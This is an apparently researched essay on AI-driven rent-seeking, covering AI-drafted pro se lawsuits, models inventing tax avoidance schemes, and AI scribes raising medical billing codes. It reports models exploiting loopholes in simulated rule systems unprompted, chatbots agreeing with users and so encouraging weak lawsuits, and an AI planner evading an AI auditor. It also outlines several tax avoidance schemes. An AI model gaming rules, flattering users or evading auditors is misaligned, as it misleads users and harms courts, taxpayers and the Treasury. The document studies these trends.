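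Growth has accelerated most clearly in legal services. U.S. Census Bureau figures show that their revenue was 14 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, with a similar rise in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue across all the services in the Bureau's survey grew by about 6 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026. Law firms' revenue has grown by about 4 per cent a year on average since the end of 2003, when it was $54 billion a quarter.

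But Zhang and colleagues found that the largest law firms billed almost the same number of hours in 2025 as in 2024, so the firms' extra revenue came mainly from higher prices. If cheaper legal work had greatly increased demand, prices should have fallen and the amount of work should have risen. The Census total also leaves out people who use AI to sue without hiring a lawyer.

No comparable counts of compliance staff exist from before and after 2022, but the profession was growing long before then. The number of women working full time as compliance officers rose from 78,000 in 2011 to 134,000 in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026). The Bureau now expects total employment of compliance officers to grow by only 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

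These totals do not show that AI has increased spending on rent-seeking, but rent-seeking activity could easily have grown without raising them. Tullock's formula predicts that spending stays level when effort becomes cheaper, even as the number of filings multiplies. The number of filings is therefore a more direct measure of that activity, and courts record every case they receive.

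## Lawsuits filed with AI

Americans without lawyers now file about twice as many federal civil lawsuits as they did before ChatGPT, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. They still rarely win. The extra cases create more work for judges and defendants, but nobody has measured how many of them deserved a hearing.

### More people suing alone

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted *pro se* litigants, people who conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, in the records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one recalled product. They also used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019. The sample included complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, written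 by lawyers as well as by pro se litigants.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases filed | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with AI text (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–22, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–22) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The detector flagged 18 per cent in early 2026. Nearly all the growth in pro se cases came from plaintiffs. Cases with a pro se plaintiff rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while cases with only a pro se defendant fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

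*The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings since fiscal 2008, found much the same rise. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, people suing without a lawyer brought 22.3 per cent of cases. Pro se filings averaged 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, a rise of 54.7 per cent, while filings of all kinds rose by only 2.9 per cent. Shah and Levy's estimate of the growth in all filings is higher, at 14 per cent, partly because they looked only at fiscal 2025, when far more people were using AI than in 2023.

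Some of these plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer in the past. Cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter, while pro se cases rose by nearly 2,300. Even if everyone who stopped using a lawyer had filed pro se instead, more than half of the extra pro se cases would still be new.

### How much of the rise AI explains

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare courts with and without it, only each court with its own past. But the timing fits that explanation. *The New Pro Se* found that the pro se share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards. The share didn't jump in the month of the release, which is consistent with people adopting the technology gradually.

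The kinds of case that grew are better evidence of AI's effect. *The New Pro Se* found that the pro se share rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases, to 35.6 per cent, but by only 0.14 points in intellectual property, which could easily be chance. If Americans had simply become keener to sue on their own, the share should have risen at least a little in every field. AI is good at writing a clear account of what happened, which is much of the early work in a civil rights or consumer credit case. A patent case also needs expert witnesses and a long exchange of evidence, and a securities fraud complaint has to meet a stricter legal standard.

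In a broader comparison, Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" by how often people sued without a lawyer (pro se) before AI. They found that the pro se share rose steeply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. But complex cases had so few pro se litigants to begin with that even a large increase hardly changed the share. Going by their figures, the number of pro se cases per court had grown by about 80 per cent in the complex group by the spring of 2025, compared with 88 per cent in the simple one. The complex group also includes insurance disputes and requests to review an agency's decision, which a layperson with a chatbot might well attempt. The flat figures for intellectual property are therefore stronger evidence than the split into two groups.

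Georgetown Law argues that economic hardship would produce the same pattern, since patent holders and shareholders tend to be well off. It reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that pro se filings rose by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots could have contributed. But hardship should also have increased the number of pro se defendants, because people who fall behind on their debts are more likely to be sued than to sue, and that number has not grown. The federal government's retreat from enforcing civil rights and consumer law is a better explanation for the rise in 2025, though it cannot explain why the pro se share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, under the previous administration.

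Measurements of AI text can also be unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes *Detection Objection*, a November 2026 study of complaints from four state courts. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so a detector has fewer clues to whether AI wrote it.

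The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). They chose these filings because AI had almost certainly helped to write them. They then estimated the share of complaints that resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints written before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people suing without a lawyer, it rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent, and among lawyers' complaints it was about a third.

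Shah and Levy's detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It is unknown how much AI writing it misses in legal documents. Their source, a public archive of documents uploaded by lawyers and journalists, also contains too few pro se complaints. The upward trend is therefore believable, but the 18 per cent figure is probably too low.

### Better-looking complaints, similar results

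*The New Pro Se* also examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints, mostly to find out what happened to those that looked AI-written. It scored each one on how even its sentence lengths were, how many words typical of AI it contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, those with high scores had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the rest. They were also more often a plaintiff's first complaint in the sample (79.4 per cent against 70.2), so habitual litigants do not account for the high-scoring complaints.

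These complaints did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others, and 48 per cent ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about 3 of the 47 flagged cases and 28 of the 333 others, too few wins for a useful comparison.

One possible reason is that federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot supplies citations more easily than facts. AI may also bring in weaker claims. Cohen-Sasson, who wrote the study, says in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI has removed two filters. People used to give up because drafting was hard or because a lawyer told them they had no case, but chatbots do the drafting and tend to agree with their users.

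Part of the gap may also arise because the study includes only closed cases. AI-flagged complaints are concentrated in the most recent years, and a case filed in 2025 that closed by the end of that year must have ended quickly. Quick endings are most often dismissals, so the flagged group would look worse even if its claims were just as good.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following each case for 180 days. Of the pro se cases that ended within that time, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent after. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and plaintiffs still won less than 1 per cent.

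Because the number of cases doubled, these shares give a rough idea of how the additional ones ended. About 2,000 more cases now finish within 180 days each quarter, of which roughly 500 settle and 1,300 are dismissed, close to the old proportions. If cheap drafting had mainly drawn in hopeless claims, dismissals should have risen much more, and if it had mainly helped people with good claims who couldn't afford a lawyer, more of the additional cases should be winning or settling.

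Individual cases have had mixed results. Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations over his son's rejection by four universities, and none took the case. He and his son used AI to sue for racial discrimination, and in one of the suits they partly defeated the university's attempt to have it dismissed. In Ohio, a woman filed five or six very long versions of her complaint. The opposing lawyer, James Tyminski, believes AI helped to write them. The court struck out most of them and then ended the case. Tyminski told Law360 he thought she would have recovered something if a lawyer had brought the case.

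### The work for judges and defendants

Every motion, response, order and hearing adds an entry to a case's docket, the court's running list of events in the case. Shah and Levy matched 46 million of these entries to their cases. Before AI, pro se cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the spring of 2025, the average had risen 38 per cent to 23.3. Because there were also many more pro se cases, the total number of these early entries per court rose by 158 per cent.

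The number of entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Contest models predict that both sides will file more when filings get cheaper, but they predict a far larger increase. Real litigants still have to gather facts, attend hearings and wait for the judge, and those tasks cost almost as much as before.

A docket entry is also a crude measure of work, because a one-line notice counts the same as a 40-page motion. Pro se cases take no longer to finish than they used to. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them. An incoherent handwritten complaint can take longer to decipher than a typed one with headings. But the mortgage lawyer Jonathan Kolodziej points out in Bradley's *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National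 Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026) that a weak claim is harder to dismiss at a glance when it looks plausible.

Almost all the evidence on defendants' costs comes from lawyers paid to defend them. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, quotes a lawyer's estimate that defending one of these cases costs 10 to 15 per cent more than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* advises businesses to budget for the same increase, but the lawyer Strom quotes works for Fisher Phillips, so the two estimates are not independent. Another defence lawyer told Strom that her opponents had answered her filings within an hour.

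People who win a lawsuit don't necessarily recover their legal fees. In California, a judge ordered a man who had repeatedly cited invented cases to pay his opponents more than $66,000 in legal fees, though their lawyers had asked for over $210,000. He appealed and filed a 456-page opening brief.

The national cost to defendants is still small. If each of the 18,280 additional pro se cases in fiscal 2025 cost the defendant $20,000, the total would be about $366 million, less than 0.1 per cent of law firms' revenue. That would be too small to show up in any of the national spending totals, though $20,000 could be a serious expense for a small employer or landlord.

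### Paying to make a weak claim go away

Defence lawyers worry most about claims that are cheaper to settle than to fight. In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) warn that polished letters and settlement demands raise a company's costs even when the claims are unsupported. Fisher Phillips describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. The judge persuaded the plaintiff to settle, which saved the employer from drafting a reply, but the settlement amount was unusual for a case brought without a lawyer.

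Filing a federal case costs $405. If 23 per cent of cases settle and the rest bring in nothing, a plaintiff who doesn't count their own time breaks even when the average settlement is about $1,760. Few companies can get a case dismissed for that amount. More than a third of pro se plaintiffs obtain a fee waiver, so for them any payment is a gain.

So far, however, court records show little sign that people are making money from weak claims. Pro se plaintiffs brought over 16 per cent of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10 per cent in 2021, according to *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026). They lost on the merits more than 40 times as often as they won, and they settled much less often than plaintiffs with lawyers. If employers were paying simply to get rid of plaintiffs, more of these cases would settle. Kolodziej, who defends mortgage companies,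 doesn't think outcomes are changing much either. But court records don't include payments that companies make in response to a letter, before anybody files a lawsuit, which is also the stage at which sending a thousand claims would be cheapest.

### Debt collectors were there first

Companies were filing lawsuits in bulk long before language models existed. A debt collector can fill in the same form thousands of times, changing only the name and the amount. Many defendants in debt and eviction cases never show up in court, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*. Georgetown Law says a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt suits that rely on winning by default.

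State courts hear over 90 per cent of American civil cases, so they could matter far more than federal courts. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and contract disputes drove the increase, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. That rise is about 65 times the total increase in federal pro se cases. Diane Robinson, of the National Center for State Courts, says nothing in the economy explains why only contract cases would rise. She suggests that debt collectors or people suing without a lawyer may be using AI, but says court administrators don't know the cause.

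AI is an unlikely cause of a jump that early. Shah and Levy found AI text in only 1 per cent of federal complaints from 2023, and a debt collector with a good template gains little from a chatbot. Georgetown Law also reports growing trouble with credit card and car loan payments since 2021, which would lead to more debt suits even without AI. The Stanford study cannot settle the question because its figure of more than a third excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

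AI could change debt-collection lawsuits more by helping defendants than by helping collectors. Suppose a collector pays $200 to file each claim for $1,500 and drops any claim that the debtor answers, because proving it would cost too much. If 70 per cent of debtors stay silent, each filing brings in $1,050 on average. If AI agents answer for so many debtors that only 10 per cent stay silent, the average falls to $150, less than the filing cost, and the collector stops filing. Fewer lawsuits would be a clear gain where the debt was wrong or already paid, but a loss to lenders, and eventually to other borrowers, where the money was owed.

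There is no sign yet that AI is leading more debtors to defend themselves in court. The federal figures show no growth in defendants without lawyers, though federal courts hear few ordinary debt cases. Free advice alone may not bring debtors to court, because those who ignore a lawsuit may not consult a chatbot either.

### Overdue access or wasted effort

The federal evidence partly supports both readings. Many of the new plaintiffs are suing for the first time, and several hundred more of them settle each quarter, which supports the case for wider access. But the poorest Americans do not seem to benefit most. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Judges also dismiss about two and a half extra cases for each extra settlement.

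Whether that is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose each dismissal costs the defendant and the court a combined $5,000. Every additional settlement then comes with $12,500 of work on dismissed claims. Many people would consider that work worthwhile if the typical settlement makes an employer pay $40,000 in wages it unlawfully withheld, because the law exists partly to make employers pay what they owe. But if the typical settlement is $3,000 paid to end a baseless claim, it adds to the waste.

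Experienced lawyers could help separate these possibilities by judging the merits of a random sample of claims filed before and after ChatGPT's release. They would read only a plain summary of each claim's facts, so they couldn't tell which complaints were old or AI-written. Dismissal rates are a poor substitute because judges also dismiss good claims that laypeople have pleaded badly.

Researchers would also need to know how much cases settle for. Court records seldom include these amounts, but companies and their liability insurers know them. If stronger claims settle for more, plaintiffs are probably collecting what they are owed. If weak and strong claims both settle for slightly less than it would cost to fight them, defendants are paying to avoid legal costs.

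Finally, somebody would have to record the defendant's legal bills, the hours judges and clerks spend, and the plaintiff's own time. The plaintiff's time matters because a person who spends 10 evenings on a lawsuit instead of 60 has gained something even if the case is still dismissed. A legal aid office could collect much of this data by offering an AI assistant to a random half of the people it has to turn away and following both halves. This would also show whether AI leads people to sue who otherwise would not.

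## Tax avoidance and the search for loopholes

Unlike a plaintiff, who faces an opponent from the start, a taxpayer looking for a loophole has only the text of the law to contend with until an auditor gets involved. Language models make that search much cheaper, and one has already devised what appears to be a new US tax scheme. The scheme would probably fail in court, but such schemes can still be profitable because the IRS audits so few tax returns.

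### How a scheme works

Many tax avoidance schemes combine rules that are reasonable on their own. The "Double Irish", which multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020, exploited a difference between Irish and American law over where a company is resident for tax purposes. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) uses the scheme as a test case, with simplified figures.

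Suppose an American software company earns $300 million a year in Germany. Its German subsidiary pays $270 million of that for the right to use the software, which leaves Germany at most $30 million to tax. The payment goes to a sister company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax. Ireland did not tax the sister company because Irish law based residence on where a company was managed. The United States based it on where a company was registered, so it treated the sister company as foreign and did not tax the money until the parent brought it home. The full scheme added a second Irish company and a Dutch one to avoid other taxes along the way. Ireland eventually closed the gap by changing its definition of residence.

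Finding such a combination takes somebody who knows several areas of law well. Many American tax specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). The researchers wrote out 36 known schemes step by step. Each scheme took at least nine hours of a specialist's time, or $9,000 at that rate, even though its outline was already public.

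### Testing language models on 36 schemes

Most of the 36 came from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. In one, a foreign investor owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The investor puts it into a trust, and after a few more steps an American taxpayer claims the $80 loss, although the foreign investor lost the money.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked four models whether each scheme was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable scheme has a reasonable basis in the law, which may protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose it. A correct scheme would also win in court. The researchers then replaced one step in each scheme so that the scheme could not work, and asked again.

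| Out of 36 schemes | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real schemes called viable | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Real schemes called correct | 26 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Sabotaged schemes called viable | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |

A specialist would have rejected all the sabotaged schemes as unviable. The first three models also rejected them all, but the researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until the models did so. In another test, the models had to supply a missing step, and even the best model's answer matched the original step only slightly more than half the time.

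The hardest task was to invent a whole scheme from the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal. The researchers gave this task to two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tax specialist judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes worked, as did 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new.

One tax avoidance scheme uses an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund when it closes the losing bet at a loss of $1 million. Other investors then put in money, reducing the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent, and the fund closes the winning bet at a gain of $1 million. The taxpayer reports $900,000 of the loss and $100,000 of the gain, a net loss of $800,000 for tax purposes, although the bets cancelled out. Congress has restricted such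 paired bets, but the scheme avoids the restriction by closing both in the same tax year.

The scheme received the top grade because it worked under the extracts of law given to the model. In a later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote that the scheme was "probably a loser in court" and that users would likely have to report it to the IRS, but they still called it a wake-up call.

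Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody seems to have publicly repeated the invention test with 2026 models. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* tests newer models on ordinary tax work. The best scores range from 71 per cent on disputes and conflicting authorities to 88 per cent on calculations. The models differ widely at finding the right rule, with GPT 5.5 scoring 44 per cent and GLM 5.3 81 per cent. A specialist would still need to check their work.

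Science's *AI models have a troubling knack for discovering legal loopholes* (2026) reports a more worrying result. Researchers put a language model in 72 simulated systems of rules, from credit card rewards to school funding formulas, and it learned to exploit loopholes without being told to. Simulations also partly answer the objection that tax law gives an AI system too little feedback to learn from, because they can score thousands of attempts without waiting years for a court ruling. But they simplify the law, so a judge might still reject a scheme that works in a simulation.

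### Why a losing argument can be worth having

Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many schemes are viable but not correct, and that their users hope to avoid an audit. Suppose a scheme would save each user $8,000 in tax, and the IRS audits one in ten users and wins four out of five of those cases. A user then keeps the money 92 per cent of the time and gains $7,360 on average, ignoring interest. That is less than the $9,000 a specialist would charge for nine hours' work. If an AI agent can do the work for $50, the scheme becomes worthwhile. If 10,000 people use it, the Treasury loses about $74 million, even though the IRS would win most of the cases if it audited everyone.

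Taxpayers get this protection from penalties only if they disclose the scheme, and disclosure makes an audit more likely. If the IRS audited every user, each would keep only $1,600 on average. That is more than the agent's fee, but perhaps not enough to make up for the trouble of an audit.

A cheap tax opinion also has to be right about whether the scheme would work under the law. A taxpayer who relied on one of the sabotaged schemes would owe the tax and could owe a penalty too, however confident the model's answer sounded. Models that tend to agree with their users are therefore a danger to taxpayers as well as to the Treasury, and they create more work for the IRS, which has to find and challenge the bad claims.

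### How much tax is at stake

Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that tax-minimisation schemes cost the American government more than $600 billion a year. Their source is the IRS's projection of the *tax gap* for 2022, which instead measures tax that people legally owed but did not pay in full and on time. Most of the gap comes from taxpayers who report too little, such as a builder who leaves out cash jobs. A legally valid scheme adds nothing to it, because the tax saved was never due.

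Avoidance makes up 1 per cent of Britain's tax gap. The same share of the American gap would be about $6 billion a year, but the two countries measure their gaps differently, and the true share could be much higher.

Fratrič and colleagues separate the *compliance gap*, the revenue lost when people don't follow the law, from the *policy gap*, the revenue lost because the law itself is flawed. Loopholes contribute to the policy gap, which official tax-gap figures mostly leave out. Fratrič and colleagues also cite an estimate that multinational companies avoid tax equal to about 10 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue by shifting profits between countries.

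### An AI planner against an AI auditor

In the MIT master's thesis *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) set two AI agents against each other. One planned transactions to reduce tax without looking suspicious, and the other wrote patterns for detecting them. The test case was a known scheme called iBOB, which passes an asset through related partnerships to raise its cost on paper, so that selling it produces little taxable gain.

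The planner repeatedly rediscovered the scheme and found more effective versions than those already known. The auditor responded with more precise patterns for detecting it, the planner changed its transactions, and the advantage shifted back and forth. Contest models would predict this when a taxpayer searching for loopholes faces an opponent. Unlike the auditor, which could only look for the scheme, a real government can also change the rule that makes it profitable.

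Fratrič and colleagues built a prototype to help governments do that. They translated some tax and company laws into a form that a computer can apply, then had a program try thousands of ways to set up a multinational company. Every complete plan produced the same sales in the same four countries, so differences in profit could come only from the legal arrangements. When the program ranked the plans by after-tax profit, there were sharp jumps in profit between groups of plans. The most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law unusually often, both of which were part of the Double Irish scheme.

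A finance ministry could run the same search on a bill before parliament votes on it. But Fratrič and colleagues knew which scheme they were looking for and chose the laws accordingly. Searching a whole tax code would mean translating far more text, which has so far required a lot of expert work. Language models may reduce that work. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that a language model was useful for turning tax law into formal rules that a logic program could check. By itself, GPT-4o, by then an old model, found a known inconsistency with only one of three ways of prompting it.

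### Tax losses as a product

The boom in American *tax-aware long-short funds* shows what can happen when automation makes tailored tax planning cheap. Investors have long sold shares that fell in price to set the losses against gains elsewhere. These funds produce such losses continuously by buying some shares and betting against others, so some positions lose money whether the market rises or falls.

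Suppose an investor sells a business at a gain of $10 million and would owe $2.38 million in tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent. The investor's fund closes positions that have lost $10 million and keeps its winning positions open. The losses cancel the gain, so the investor owes nothing for now, even if the fund as a whole has made money. The tax falls due when the fund closes the winning positions, but the investor can put that off for many years.

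Tax-aware funds have attracted more than $150 billion in three years, according to Hedgeweek's *IRS signals potential crackdown on AQR-linked tax-aware trading*. 龙's Chinese-language article *避税Alpha* reports that around 2023 the hedge fund firm AQR Capital Management began large-scale marketing of accounts tailored to each client's tax position. AQR's tax-aware products grew from $3 billion to nearly $70 billion in three years.

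Little of this growth seems to come from AI agents. Reports on the funds don't mention language models, and AQR was using computer models to choose investments long before ChatGPT. Rising share prices also left wealthy Americans with large gains to shelter. Still, demand for tax planning grew quickly once software could tailor it to thousands of clients. AI agents could similarly tailor planning that depends on contracts and case law instead of share prices.

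On 28 September 2026 the IRS acted against several other tax strategies and warned about some of the trades these funds make. Its firmest step was a ruling on exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies* (Almazora, 2026) describes how investors put shares that have risen in value into a new ETF, usually without owing tax. The ETF then exchanges those shares with a bank for different ones, and the investors get a new portfolio without paying tax on their gains. The IRS will now tax these investors as if they had made the exchange with the bank themselves.

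Investors have used contributions of this kind to start more than 100 ETFs since 2021, with over $20 billion at launch, though not all of them then swapped the shares. The government was slow to act at first, but it issued the ruling only about ten weeks after officials warned publicly about the practice in July 2026.

The ruling may not end the practice. Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, expects planners to change the timing of the steps or avoid formal commitments between the parties. The government's position is strong on the facts in the ruling but more open to challenge when the facts differ. AI agents could make it much cheaper to search for such variations and draft the documents for each.

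The IRS was more cautious about the long-short funds. It accepted that broad strategies based on shares can be ordinary tax planning, and concentrated on trades designed to produce losses that investors can deduct from their salaries. In one such trade, a fund enters into paired currency contracts and chooses the lower-taxed treatment only for the contract that makes money. HedgeCo Insights' *AQR’s $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the IRS did not change the rules for these trades in its notice, but warned that future guidance could apply retroactively.

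AQR says its strategies exist mainly to earn investment returns. Its Delphi Plus fund, the best known of the funds that generate such losses, more than doubled its assets in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all of that growth came before the notice, so it does not show whether the warning worked. JPMorgan and AllianceBernstein are preparing their own tax-efficient products.

### More AI and fewer auditors at the IRS

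The IRS also uses AI, with 126 projects under way or in use in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 126 projects, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Typically, the software gives each return a risk score and an official decides whether to investigate. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

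The IRS lost many of the people who would act on the results. Its workforce shrank by 30 per cent in the first year of President Trump's second term, and its IT staff by 42 per cent, according to FedScoop. GAO found that the agency's research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and that the team overseeing AI had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. An official said one model for choosing which returns to audit might go unused because the IRS might not have enough auditors to follow up.

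Before these cuts, the IRS audited fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, though it audits the very rich more often. Officials told GAO that staff cuts would lead to fewer audits, which would leave less data for training the models. Better data matters because the methods for selecting returns to audit are imprecise. A Treasury watchdog found that a high percentage of the audits resulting from these methods ended with no change in the tax owed, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

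### Whether cheaper search favours the taxpayer or the state

A government has more reason to search for loopholes than any one taxpayer. Suppose a loophole would save each of 5,000 people $20,000 a year in tax. None of them would pay more than a few years' worth of that saving to find it, but the Treasury would lose $100 million a year. With the same AI tools, the Treasury could spend $1 million on the search and recover the cost within four days of closing the loophole. Closing it would also stop all 5,000 people from using it, whereas a company that wins one lawsuit may have to fight the next from the beginning.

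Researchers can help the government find loopholes before tax avoiders do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the IRS but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to use AI to avoid tax.

The state still has to close a loophole after finding it. Cheaper search probably helps when the IRS can act by interpreting existing law, as it tried to do with the ETF exchange. When closing the loophole requires new legislation, each year of the delays that worry Schneier would cost the Treasury another $100 million in the example. If nobody closes it, the one-sided spending model suggests that cheap planning could eventually let a taxpayer avoid much of their tax bill while spending little.

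Taxpayers' advantage lasts longer when a scheme depends on their particular circumstances. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left out schemes that rely on uncertain valuations, such as a low price for shares in a family business. No single ruling can settle what thousands of businesses are worth, and an agent can prepare a separate argument for each owner. General anti-avoidance rules would give officials broader grounds to reject artificial arrangements, but someone would still have to examine the cases.

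For the next few years, cheaper searches for loopholes will therefore probably help American taxpayers more than the IRS. Taxpayers can use better agents at once, while the IRS is short of auditors and Congress is slow to amend the law. The government could reverse that advantage for loopholes in the text of the law if it checked bills with AI before passing them and employed enough people to act on the findings. Disputes over individual facts would still take up auditors' time.

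## Medical billing: hospitals' AI against insurers' AI

American hospitals use AI to document and bill for more complicated cases, and insurers use it to check and reduce the bills. Both sides have good tools, whereas in tax one side is better equipped for now. Bills have still gone up, and there is no evidence yet that arguing over them has become less expensive.

### How a conversation becomes a payment

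American insurers usually pay doctors by billing code. The code for an office visit has a level, up to 5, and higher levels pay more. The level depends on how long the visit took or how complicated the doctor's decisions were, and the doctor's own notes are the evidence for both. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a fixed sum that depends on the patient's diagnosis. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia, can move the stay into a higher-paying tier.

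Suppose a patient comes in with a sore knee and mentions forgetting to take some blood pressure tablets. The doctor examines the knee, tells the patient to take the tablets and types two lines of notes about the knee. The clinic bills a level 3 visit and receives $100. An *AI scribe*, software that listens to the visit and drafts the notes, would also have recorded the blood pressure problem and the doctor's advice about it. With those in the notes, the clinic might bill level 4 and receive $140 for the same care.

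The scribe has raised the clinic's *coding intensity*, which is how severe or complex visits look in the billing codes, regardless of the care the patient received. Billing for more than the facts justify is called *upcoding*. The extra $40 in the example may not be upcoding, because the doctor did deal with two problems.

Insurers can resist both before and after treatment. They require *prior authorisation* for many treatments, so the doctor must get approval in advance. They also review claims afterwards. In *automated downcoding*, an insurer uses software to pay for a level 4 visit at the level 3 rate, often without anybody reading the notes.

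### What AI scribes add to revenue

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They compared the change in billing among the 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with the change among the rest. The government's Medicare scheme prices each service in relative value units. Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, which UCSF says is a 5.8 per cent rise. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician.

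Most of the increase probably came from seeing more patients, which is productive work rather than rent-seeking. Billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units, or about $1.30, while physicians with a scribe saw 0.8 more patients a week. Even if a visit were worth only two units, the extra visits would account for 1.6 units of the 1.81-unit increase, though the estimate of extra visits is imprecise. A later study, summarised by Advisory Board (2026), similarly found about half an extra visit a week and $167 more revenue a month per clinician.

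Two companies that sell scribes advertise gains about four times UCSF's. One told customers to expect an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and the other reported $1,004 a month at a hospital group where the number of level 4 and level 5 visits had risen. Vendors presumably publicise their best results, but hospitals that buy a scribe to raise revenue may also use it differently from UCSF, which set its physicians no new targets. UCSF's physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, so the study can't fully separate the scribe's effect from other differences between adopters and their colleagues.

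### The anaemia diagnosis

The insurers' main evidence concerns hospital stays. In March 2026 Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (a federation of insurers), published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of claims from April 2022 to March 2025. It found that the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent at the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent at the rest.

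Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which shows up in claims data. They divided the hospitals into two groups: those where the diagnosis had become more than 30 per cent more common, and the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
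| Fast-rising hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

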